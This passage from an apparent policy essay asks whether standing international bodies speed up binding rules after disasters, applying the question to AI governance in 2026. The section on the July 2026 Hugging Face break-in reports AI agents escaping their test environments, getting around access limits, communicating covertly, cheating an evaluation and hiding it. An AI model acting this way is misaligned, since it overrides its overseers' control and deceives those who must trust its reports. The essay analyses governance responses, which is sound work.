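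Kravik puts more blame on rivalry between the great powers, which can no longer negotiate new binding rules with one another. Kravik thinks the law of the sea has kept developing partly because states avoided permanent forums that can decide only by consensus. This supports the worry about shelter, but only for organizations that need consensus, which the IMO and ICAO do not.

#### When states choose soft law on purpose

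Some standing bodies cannot adopt treaties. Standing financial committees of this kind responded to the 2008 banking crisis with soft law, including the Basel III capital standards. Vabulas and Snidal (2014), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, argue that states choose informal bodies over formal ones when they want more speed, flexibility or ambiguity, or weaker enforcement. On this view, governments chose these bodies to avoid binding rules, so the bodies themselves are not what prevents such rules.

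Whether a rule is binding only partly indicates how much effect it has, because soft law is not always weaker. Pauwelyn and colleagues say that governments expect closer compliance with some financial and internet standards than with many treaties.

It is hard to show that an organization prevented a stricter global rule that states would otherwise have adopted. The governments that opposed the Swiss amendment in Vienna could have refused to ratify a treaty written anywhere else. Groups of willing states could also go further, as European governments did on ferries, reactors and offshore drilling. Organizations are more likely to delay stricter rules than to prevent them, because supporters may spend years seeking consensus there before trying another route.

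### What these cases can and cannot show

Nineteen events are enough to disprove sweeping claims, such as that states never make binding law without an organization or always do so with one. They can also show how a cause works, as the stalled SOLAS amendments do, but not how often organizations turn disasters into law.

One reason is that most of these events are famous, some of them because new law followed. Accidents that led to no new rule are easier to overlook. The score of 11 out of 13 would look very different if the IMO and ICAO had also changed nothing after a hundred other fatal accidents. Research on crises often has this limit. Wilkinson and colleagues, for example, chose their three crises to differ in global impact and type of response, and they say their study is not a comprehensive audit.

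The cases are also not independent. The 13 events with a clear mandate involve only five organizations, and the IMO and ICAO account for seven of those events. If those two organizations are unusual, perhaps because ships and aircraft must meet the requirements of foreign ports and airports, the pattern may not hold for others.

A stronger test would start from a list of all disasters above a certain size in several fields, whether or not any law followed. For each disaster, researchers would record the organization, its mandate and its amendment procedure as they stood the day before. They would then have to compare disasters with similar costs, harm abroad and positions among the leading states. Because they could not assign organizations to fields at random, part of the selection problem would remain.

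## Artificial intelligence: the bodies that exist and the incident of July 2026

Governments have now created several international bodies for AI: a UN scientific panel, a UN conference on AI governance and a network of national testing institutes. They have also drawn up a treaty at the Council of Europe, and 37 of them have signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. But no body that includes both the United States and China can make binding rules on AI, as the IMO can on ships. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into another company's systems. The diplomatic response shows what the new bodies can and cannot do.

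### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly established two AI bodies on 26 August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve as individuals, not as government representatives. According to the UN, the Secretary-General recommended the candidates and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments discuss the panel's findings and their own policies.

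The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes annual reports and shorter briefs on particular issues, but only on non-military AI. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes the reports as relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The UN's technology envoy coordinates the secretariat, which includes staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The secretariat does not direct the research, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

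The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 163 countries sent delegations and more than 3,000 people took part. The second session is due in New York in May 2027, according to beSpacific's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks*.

These bodies have nearly universal reach, recognized experts and permanent staff, but no power to make rules. UN News (2026) calls the panel's role scientific rather than regulatory, and the Dialogue is a forum for discussion. Governments are not due to review either body until 2027 or 2028. Tony Oweke, a former Kenyan diplomatic adviser who helped secure their creation, told Stokel-Walker that the review could give them "more teeth". He added that any UN member can propose a General Assembly resolution on AI before then, but it would normally be soft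 law.

The panel could still contribute to a later treaty, as the scientific bodies under the Vienna Convention did to the Montreal Protocol on ozone. Unlike those bodies, however, the AI panel does not belong to a framework convention.

### The network of safety institutes

Governments have much of their technical expertise on advanced AI in national institutes that test models for dangerous abilities. In November 2024, several of these institutes formed an international network. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not China.

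The network helps the institutes compare testing methods and run joint exercises. It has no founding treaty and cannot adopt rules for its members or for companies. It resembles the informal bodies that set international financial standards, except that most of the institutes have no regulatory powers at home. Some institutes have tested models before release, but generally only with the developer's agreement.

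After an accident, the network could supply experts who already know one another. Governments would still have to take any proposal for a binding rule elsewhere, and Chinese officials might not accept findings from a group that does not include them.

### The Council of Europe convention

The first treaty to set rules for AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It opened for signature in September 2024, and states outside Europe can join. The United States signed it on the first day, but China has not.

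The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In a commentary written after the WAICO signing in July 2026, the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras reports that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed the convention and none had ratified it. If that is still the case, the convention binds no state more than two years after it opened for signature. The Council's Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which had the same threshold, took 32 months to enter into force.

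Even if it were in force, the convention would have limited effect on the most advanced AI systems. It requires governments to ensure that public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, but lets each government decide how to deal with risks from private companies. It excludes national defence and allows exceptions for national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The agents in the July incident were being trained and tested, so the convention might not have covered them.

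### WAICO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization. It will have a decision-making Council of member states and a secretariat.

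SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 countries, of which 29 were original signatories and eight followed. They include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan, Britain or any member of the European Union.

SESEC calls all 37 countries members, but "signatories" is more accurate. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) describes representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signing the agreement on 31 July. The agreement enters into force once three governments ratify it, and it is not clear whether that has happened yet. SESEC reports that WAICO was still settling its leadership.

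Magliveras summarizes the functions that the agreement gives WAICO:

- matching members that need AI technology with members that can supply it;
- helping countries develop the skills and capacity to use AI;
- coordinating members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- encouraging joint research and open-source AI;
- supporting global AI governance and working with the UN and other organizations.

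The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. Of WAICO's functions, its work on governance rules and standards comes closest to lawmaking, but none includes an express power to bind members like the ICAO Council's power to adopt standards. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might still produce binding principles without a further treaty, and that its work could then influence UN discussions. This is speculative until WAICO starts work, but China has a clear interest in bringing texts that 37 governments have discussed into wider negotiations.

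#### How the Council would vote

WAICO's Council can meet only if at least two thirds of its members attend. It must first try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members "present and voting".

Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision if all 29 original signatories were members, and that one vote would be enough if there were only three members. Both figures are too low if everyone present votes. With 29 members, two thirds is 19.3, so at least 20 must attend. Two thirds of 20 is 13.3, so a decision needs at least 14 votes. With three members, at least two must attend, and a decision needs at least two votes.

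| Members | Minimum attendance | Votes needed if only the minimum attend | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 |

*The table assumes that nobody abstains.*

Magliveras's figures would be right if one member attended but abstained and the Council followed the usual practice in international organizations of not counting abstentions as votes. Nineteen members would then vote, and 13 would be a two-thirds majority. With three members, one vote in favour and one abstention would be enough. More abstentions would lower the requirement further. The Council's rules of procedure will need to settle whether abstentions count, since the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety do count them when deciding whether to call an amendment conference.

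Even with the corrected figures, fewer than half of the members could decide for all of them. With 37 members and full attendance, 13 votes against would block a proposal.

#### What a low threshold achieves

The first two conventions after Chernobyl also needed only three states to enter into force, but the United States and the Soviet Union had both supported them. WAICO could begin work with three members that have little advanced AI between them. The Convention on Nuclear Safety avoided a similar problem by requiring ratifications from states with reactors.

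China's participation would make WAICO more important than a minor regional body, because China is one of the two leading AI powers. But WAICO's rules could not bind the United States, and so could not oblige the US government to regulate OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Magliveras doubts WAICO's future if few other signatories ratify. Members can withdraw with at least a year's notice.

Under the agreement, members will pay contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, and the Council can accept money from companies, individuals and other organizations if this does not distort WAICO's purposes. Having several sources of income could protect WAICO from a funding shock like the one the WHO suffered when the United States left, but companies that contribute may gain influence.

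### What the older agencies could regulate

ICAO, the IMO and the WHO could use their existing procedures to make binding rules on AI within their own fields. ICAO's Council could adopt a standard for AI that helps fly aircraft or direct air traffic. The IMO could amend SOLAS to cover ships that navigate without a crew, and its members have been working on a code for autonomous ships. The WHO can make regulations on diagnostic procedures, which might include software that reads medical scans. The WHO has so far issued only guidance on AI in health, and the United States is no longer a member.

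How quickly governments respond to an AI failure could therefore depend on the field in which it happens. If an air-traffic system using AI caused a collision, ICAO could send governments a draft standard and adopt it within months, but no agency would have a comparable procedure if a similar model broke into a bank or a laboratory.

The older agencies also find it easier to regulate how a technology is used than how it is developed. ICAO could require an airline's software to meet a safety standard, but it would struggle to justify rules on how OpenAI trains a general-purpose model or isolates it during tests. The ITU's mandate is closer to computer networks, and its Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, has argued that technical standards can turn broad promises on AI safety into practical requirements. But companies are generally free to ignore ITU standards, and the agency's authority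 over the internet is still disputed.

The UN Security Council has the strongest legal power. Its decisions on threats to international peace can bind every UN member. In 2004, for example, it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. But it has no permanent staff of AI experts, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution.

| Body | Subject | United States and China | Power to bind |
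|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | Evidence on non-military AI | Independent experts, not governments | None |
| Global Dialogue | AI governance | Open to both | None |
| Network of safety institutes | Testing of advanced AI | United States only | None |
| Council of Europe convention | AI and human rights | United States signed; China did not | Only parties, once in force |
| WAICO | Civilian AI cooperation | China only | No express power to make AI rules |
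| ICAO and the IMO | AI in aircraft and ships | Both are members | Yes, within their fields |
| UN Security Council | Threats to international peace | Both have vetoes | Yes, all UN members |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an American company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, agents whose cybersecurity skills OpenAI was testing left their test environments and broke into the platform.

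*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, places the wider incident between May and July. No human directed the agents' individual steps. The agents got around restrictions on their access, communicated when they were supposed to work separately, cheated in an evaluation and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

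The facts of the incident were easier to establish than those of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, because both companies published accounts and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently. Governments did not have to argue about who was responsible, though they could still disagree about why it had happened and what to do.

#### The panel's account

The UN panel made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief, released on 21 September, about two months after the break-in. The General Assembly had appointed the panel's members five months before the incident reached another company. The UN therefore did not need to find experts and negotiate their terms afterwards, which can be one advantage of having a body already in place.

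Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said three conditions for losing control had occurred together outside a laboratory: an AI system with a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it to do so. The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, limit or stop an autonomous AI system. It gave no probability or date for a severe case, but said stopping these agents did not prove that people could control more capable ones.

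The panel notes in its brief that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This is a good argument for sharing reports across borders, but the panel's mandate prevented it from drafting a rule based on it. The panel reviewed practices in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments and made no recommendations.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticize the brief for treating the breach mainly as a failure to align a model with human intentions. They think this plays down OpenAI's failure to supervise its tests and neglects corporate liability, for which well-tested law exists. They also object to the panel's choice of case and say the panel is not transparent enough.

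The criticism of the framing is partly fair, but the panel did say the immediate lesson was that basic security practices had been overlooked. The two explanations are compatible, since poor security can let out a system that poor training has made prone to breaking rules, but the remedies differ. National courts and regulators can deal with a careless company. If many developers use the same flawed training methods, governments have more reason to agree on common standards.

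### The Security Council meeting

France, which held the presidency of the Security Council in September, called a high-level meeting on AI for 23 September. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, so the company's agents had affected at least one country besides the United States.

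Bengio spoke along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) shows that their requests on incidents overlapped:

- Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast, accurate reporting and secure channels through which governments and technical experts could share warnings.
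- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted governments to notify one another of incidents that matter for global security.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to have to share full records of what their agents had done.

Within weeks of the Chernobyl disaster, the Soviet leader, whose government ran the reactor, called for international rules. The head of OpenAI made a similar call in 2026, but only governments, not companies, can propose or ratify a treaty, and governments disagreed.

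*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the Security Council meeting, summarizes several governments' positions. The French foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. Britain's foreign secretary called for transparency from AI companies and better protection against accidents. China's ambassador called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight. Russia's representative said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus.

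Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said rapid progress was no reason to pause and warned against letting international dialogue "drift toward global governance". BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global limits or should be left largely to the market.

The meeting was a briefing, so the Council did not vote on a rule. A binding rule could have passed only if at least the United States, China and Russia had not vetoed it. The Council could bring the subject to ministers' attention within about two months, but it could not take the place of a specialized agency that had a draft its main members were ready to accept.

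Groups of like-minded governments also acted outside the Council. Finland and Norway led one declaration. A declaration can show which governments support common rules and give those governments a text to build on, but it creates no legal duty, as was the case with the Vienna Declaration after Fukushima.

### The US–China incident channel

China's president, Xi Jinping, made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. At the end of the visit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). This was the most concrete result of the diplomacy that followed the July incident, although the two countries' broader rivalry gave them other reasons to want such a channel.

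The United States and China do not yet have a binding agreement on the incident line. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI and that US officials had announced plans for the line before the two presidents met. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. They announced the AI channel only in separate statements.

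Those statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), use slightly different terms. The White House referred to a channel for "SI incidents", using "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese government referred to "AI incidents". The two terms may mean the same thing, but neither statement defined an incident.

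The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 11 November that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two countries would use talks in Shenzhen to share methods of testing AI and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. The talks had not taken place by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

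Neither government appears to have published any results since then, so as of 5 December it is unclear whether the dialogue took place. There is no public evidence that the channel is working, and they have published nothing as detailed as the hotline memorandum of 1963.

#### What the channel would need

Two governments can set up a channel without an international agency, a voting procedure or ratification by many countries, but they need a rule for deciding when to use it. The United States and China could adapt the four-question test in the International Health Regulations. For example, they could ask whether an AI agent had acted outside its developer's control and whether it could affect systems abroad.

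They would also have to get the information from companies, since OpenAI's staff would normally know about an escaped agent before any US official. A reliable promise to warn China would therefore depend on US rules requiring companies to report quickly to the government, and on comparable rules in China.

Both governments would also have reasons to stay silent. A prompt warning could reveal what an unreleased model can do, or a weakness in a company's security that the other side could exploit. China might never learn of an incident inside an American laboratory unless someone disclosed it, so the promise to warn would be harder to check than the US-Soviet rules on encounters at sea.

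### The response compared with Chernobyl

No new binding international rule on AI has followed the July incident. The panel's brief, the Finnish and Norwegian declaration and the announcement of the US–China channel create no legal duties. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, binds companies that offer AI models in the EU and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but it does not create duties between the United States and China.

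Between four and five months passed from the break-in to early December, slightly less than the time between the Chernobyl explosion and the adoption of the first two nuclear conventions.

| Step | After Chernobyl | After the July 2026 incident |
|---|---|---|
| A standing body holds a special or high-level meeting | 25 days | About 2 months |
| Experts discuss or publish a detailed account | 4 months | About 2 months |
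| Governments order a draft treaty | 25 days | None announced |
| Governments adopt binding rules | 5 months | None after 4 to 5 months |
| The first rule enters into force | 6 months | None |

The companies' disclosures helped the UN panel produce an expert account sooner than the Soviet scientists did in Vienna. The clearest difference is that in 2026 there was no equivalent of the IAEA's Board to then order a draft treaty, and no agreed text on notification to start from, although several speakers at the Security Council wanted similar rules.

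Chernobyl is an exceptionally high standard, though. None of the binding texts examined in the other cases was adopted faster than the two conventions that followed it, and even rules that states made through standing organizations took a median of 24 months. By that median, a binding AI rule would not be late until July 2028, so the lack of one in December 2026 is weak evidence of whether governments will eventually adopt one.

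### Whether the incident was a fair test

The most obvious objection to the comparison is that the July incident did little damage. No deaths or injuries have been reported. Three Mile Island may be a closer match than Chernobyl, because it also caused alarm but little harm. The IAEA's members responded to that accident only with guidelines, so an AI agency might have done no better in 2026.

However, governments have made binding agreements after events that did little damage, such as the Cuban missile crisis and the Sandoz fire. They can respond to the harm an event leads them to expect as well as the harm it has already done. The July incident showed a possible route to a much larger failure, but the panel could not say how likely that failure was.

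A lack of attention also cannot explain why no treaty talks began after the incident. The Center on International Cooperation found that 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's September debate mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier. Many speakers were concerned about access to AI or its economic effects, so the count reflects more than alarm about the break-in. But ministers in the Security Council discussed loss of control over AI, and the presidents of the two leading AI powers agreed on an incident channel that week.

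The main governments' reluctance explains it better. The United States, where OpenAI is based, rejected moves towards global governance, and Russia wanted controls to stay national. Oweke told Stokel-Walker that persuading the US government to give the UN a larger role would be "an extremely uphill task". A suitable agency would not have removed that opposition, just as the IAEA could not overcome American and Russian objections to the Swiss amendment after Fukushima.

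An agency might have made a difference on incident reports, a narrower subject. A duty to notify other governments is a small burden compared with limits on training or releasing models, and the companies involved supported some form of reporting. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization in London, suggests that the UN concentrate on cross-border work such as monitoring AI incidents. If a standing organization and a set of guidelines had already existed, governments could have started drafting a notification rule in August 2026. They would have needed to agree on what an AI incident is, but that would have been easier than agreeing on a treaty on the technology as a whole.

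The July incident therefore fits the weak form of the claim, that states act faster when an organization with the right mandate already exists, but it is not strong evidence for it. The limited damage and the US position could each explain the lack of a binding rule. A better test would be an AI accident that seriously harmed several countries and led the main governments to want new duties. If they then spent a year arguing over where to negotiate, it would be much clearer that the lack of an organization had caused the delay.

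## Proposals for an AI organization, and the objections

Since 2023 researchers, governments and the UN Secretary-General have proposed several ways to organize international rules on AI. The historical cases suggest a way to compare them, which is to ask what would have to exist before an AI disaster for binding rules to follow it quickly. Four things seem to matter most:

- a forum with authority over AI to which both the United States and China belong;
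- experts whom both governments trust to establish what happened;
- a nearly finished text;
- a legal route that does not depend on dozens of ratifications.

An agency with powers like ICAO's could supply all four, but it would be the hardest to create. The other proposals would not supply as much, but they require less of governments.

### A new agency

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023), an early statement of the agency idea, describes four possible bodies. One would build scientific agreement about AI's risks and benefits, and another would set standards and help governments apply them. A third would widen access to advanced AI, and a fourth would bring researchers together to work on safety. The UN scientific panel now does much of the work proposed for the first. Only the standard-setting body could write new rules after a disaster.

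An international AI agency, often called an "IAEA for AI", could draft rules but not make them binding if it had only the IAEA's powers over reactor safety. ICAO is a better model for making rules quickly, because its Council can adopt standards without waiting for states to ratify them.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) builds on the aviation and shipping precedents. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether each government's regulation of AI met international minimum standards. Other governments could then refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries specialized chips. The agency would not need its own power to punish. The IMO similarly relies on foreign ports to turn away unsafe ships. The method would work less well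 against a country whose trade others depend on, which is true of both leading AI powers.

Some political leaders have also suggested using trade as leverage. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) describes a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November. In a video message, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, wanted it to be a condition of sale that buyers can cut off an AI model in an emergency. A government can impose such a condition without an international agency, but a company may give up a small market rather than comply.

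### Singapore's framework convention

On 26 September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should explore all options, including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He also thought an institution might be needed to set common technical standards, and gave the ITU and the IAEA as examples (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He thought it was too late to halt AI development but called for testing before release, limits on what autonomous systems can do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave.

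A convention would give its parties a mandate and regular meetings before they had agreed on every technical detail. The standards institution would supply experts and write draft requirements. But the ITU's technical standards and the IAEA's safety standards are not generally binding. A new institution modeled on those bodies would therefore speed up lawmaking only if the convention let its parties turn standards into binding annexes. Balakrishnan did not propose a procedure for this.

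Earlier framework conventions have had mixed results. States adopted the Montreal Protocol only 30 months after the ozone convention. The climate convention, which Garekar uses to explain Singapore's idea, has moved more slowly, partly because its parties never agreed on a general voting rule and so decide by consensus. States drafting an AI convention would therefore do well to settle voting and amendment rules in the original text, before governments know which later rules they will want to block.

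Singapore joined the declaration led by Finland and Norway, in which more than 20 countries and the European Union called for binding international government oversight of the most advanced models to replace self-regulation by companies. President Recep Tayyip Erdogan of Turkey also asked for a common legal framework.

### Guterres's call for a framework by 2027

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" at the Barbados summit. Reports differ on how much he asked for. The UN's own news report, carried by allAfrica, quotes a call for states to "begin discussions". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged them to develop the framework within a year, and The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) also gives 2027 as the target. The accounts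 are compatible, but beginning discussions is a much smaller commitment than developing a framework within a year.

The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Guterres also wanted countries to learn from one another's serious incidents and near misses. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that he asked for comparable evaluations and common terminology but accepted that national approaches would differ. An agreed definition of an AI incident would be useful on its own, since the planned US–China channel still lacks one.

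It is unclear whether the framework would be binding. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres asked the Security Council the next day for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but only for a "framework" on AI risks in general. A voluntary framework could still give later negotiators a text to start from, as the IAEA's pre-Chernobyl guidelines did.

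The timetable is ambitious. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the idea. Many governments are also new to the subject. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue in July had never before taken part in any discussion on AI.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain is about to take over the presidency of the G20 and will host its summit in Manchester in November 2027, as Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, notes. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

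- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, reports that Britain will first seek agreement on technical standards. Burnham hopes to follow the example of Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis.

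The plan would provide a draft and a forum that, unlike WAICO and the network of safety institutes, includes both the United States and China. But the G20 has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or power to bind its members. The financial precedent also suggests that the result would be soft law, like the Basel III standards. The British government has not said whether the compact would be binding. The compact's section on reporting incidents would be the easiest to turn into a treaty later, if negotiators made it specific enough.

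### Treaty texts and crisis powers prepared in advance

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House consider enforceable global rules on AI close to impossible at present, and advise governments to draft treaty texts now for use after a crisis. They cite as a precedent the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. A US-led draft existed years before enough governments were ready to accept it.

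They recommend that governments agree beforehand on a treaty's scope, main duties and general approach to compliance. The text should be modular, so that negotiators can choose the parts that fit the crisis, and should use existing enforcement bodies where possible. Governments could leave the harder questions of enforcement, cost and sovereignty until they approve the treaty. That would make drafting easier, but a text that leaves those questions open may be further from taking effect than it appears. WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement without its most disputed part and still have not been able to sign it.

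In the Kigali example, governments had a forum as well as a draft. The parties to the Montreal Protocol already met every year and could adopt amendments. An AI draft would have no such forum. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that governments discuss texts informally at the UN's Global Dialogue, but the Dialogue cannot adopt a treaty.

Their other main proposal is to give national safety institutes formal duties in a crisis. Governments would also pass laws that let them demand data from companies or temporarily restrict an AI system, under conditions set in advance and subject to court review. The international network of institutes could host rapid-response teams, at first from allied countries. These measures would help governments quickly find out what had happened, though a team of American allies might not convince China.

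| Proposal | What it could supply before a disaster | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agency with powers like ICAO's | Forum, experts, drafts and a fast legal route | US and Chinese agreement to create it |
| Singapore's convention and standards institution | Mandate, meetings, experts and draft standards | No amendment procedure proposed yet |
| Guterres's framework | Common terms, testing methods and incident reports | Unclear legal form |
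| Manchester Compact | Draft standards and a forum with both leading powers | No power to bind and no permanent staff |
| Chatham House's prepared texts and crisis mandates | Draft treaty and national experts with legal powers | No forum able to adopt the treaty |

### A worked example

An invented incident can show how much time a framework convention might save. All the figures in this example are illustrations and not forecasts.

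Suppose 60 states, including the United States and China, have joined a framework convention on AI safety. Each must name an authority for AI incidents, require developers to report incidents to it, and warn the other parties of any that could affect them. A technical annex contains the detailed rules. The convention has a small secretariat and a standing technical committee, which has already published a voluntary code on isolating AI agents during tests.

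The parties can change the annex by a two-thirds vote after three months' notice. An amendment takes effect 12 months after adoption unless more than a third of the parties (at least 21) object within the first eight months. An amendment that takes effect does not bind the parties that objected to it.

An agent then escapes from a company's test through an internet connection that staff had left open. It disrupts electricity networks in four countries, and two million people lose power for three days. Many governments want to require companies to isolate such tests and have an independent evaluator check the isolation. The table compares how they might adopt this rule under the convention with how they might do so if no AI treaty, agency or draft existed.

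| Months after the incident | With the convention | Starting from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The government concerned warns the other parties within 72 hours | The government concerned has no duty to warn anyone |
| 1 | The technical committee obtains the company's records | Governments argue about the cause |
| 3 | The committee turns its voluntary code into a draft amendment | Governments propose three different forums |
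| 4 | The secretariat sends the amendment to all parties | The argument over the forum continues |
| 7 | The parties adopt it by 46 votes to 8 | The argument over the forum continues |
| 10 | The period for objections is open | The UN General Assembly votes to start negotiations |
| 15 | The period closes with five objections | A negotiating committee discusses the scope of a treaty |
| 19 | The rule takes effect for 55 states | The committee is writing its first full draft |
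| 36 | In force | A conference adopts the treaty |
| 66 | In force | The treaty takes effect after 30 ratifications |

*Illustration only. The incident, votes and dates are invented.*

The convention saves 47 months in this example. It saves 29 of them before adoption, because the parties already have a forum, a draft and access to the facts, and the other 18 through the opt-out procedure.

The invented treaty is not unusually slow. Negotiators took five years to write the UN cybercrime convention after the General Assembly voted to start. Historically, the median time from adoption to taking effect is about 18 months for opt-out rules and 55 months for treaties negotiated through organizations. If the invented rules matched those medians, the annex rule would take effect in month 25 and the treaty in month 91.

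A prepared draft without a convention would save less time. If it brought adoption forward from month 36 to month 15, and ratification still took 30 months, the treaty would take effect in month 45. Negotiators could shorten the wait by requiring only three ratifications, as they did after Chernobyl, but the treaty would then achieve little unless the states with the leading AI companies were among the first to join.

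The example leaves out the years governments would have spent negotiating the convention. They would have done the hardest work before the incident, when they had less reason to compromise. The example also assumes that no crucial state objects. If the company were American and the United States were one of the five objectors, the rule would bind 55 states but not the one where the agent escaped.

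Negotiators could try to prevent this with a version of the SOLAS tonnage test, under which an amendment would fail if the objectors held at least half of the world's computing power for AI. But research cited by Wilkinson and colleagues found that the United States hosts most AI supercomputers, so the test could give one government a veto over every amendment.

### The objection that governments are unwilling

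Critics of a new agency can argue that the main obstacle is a lack of political will in Washington and Beijing, so another forum would change little. The US position has been consistent. In September 2025 White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States would "totally reject" international bodies' attempts to exert centralized control over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, urged governments to see AI as an opportunity and to form partnerships among free-market economies. Kratsios took the same position at the Security Council in September 2026. That week President Donald Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", according to Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI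 safety* (2026).

The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. But Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) or training methods. China might therefore join an AI organization and then resist the inspections that would make it effective, whereas the United States objects to the organization itself.

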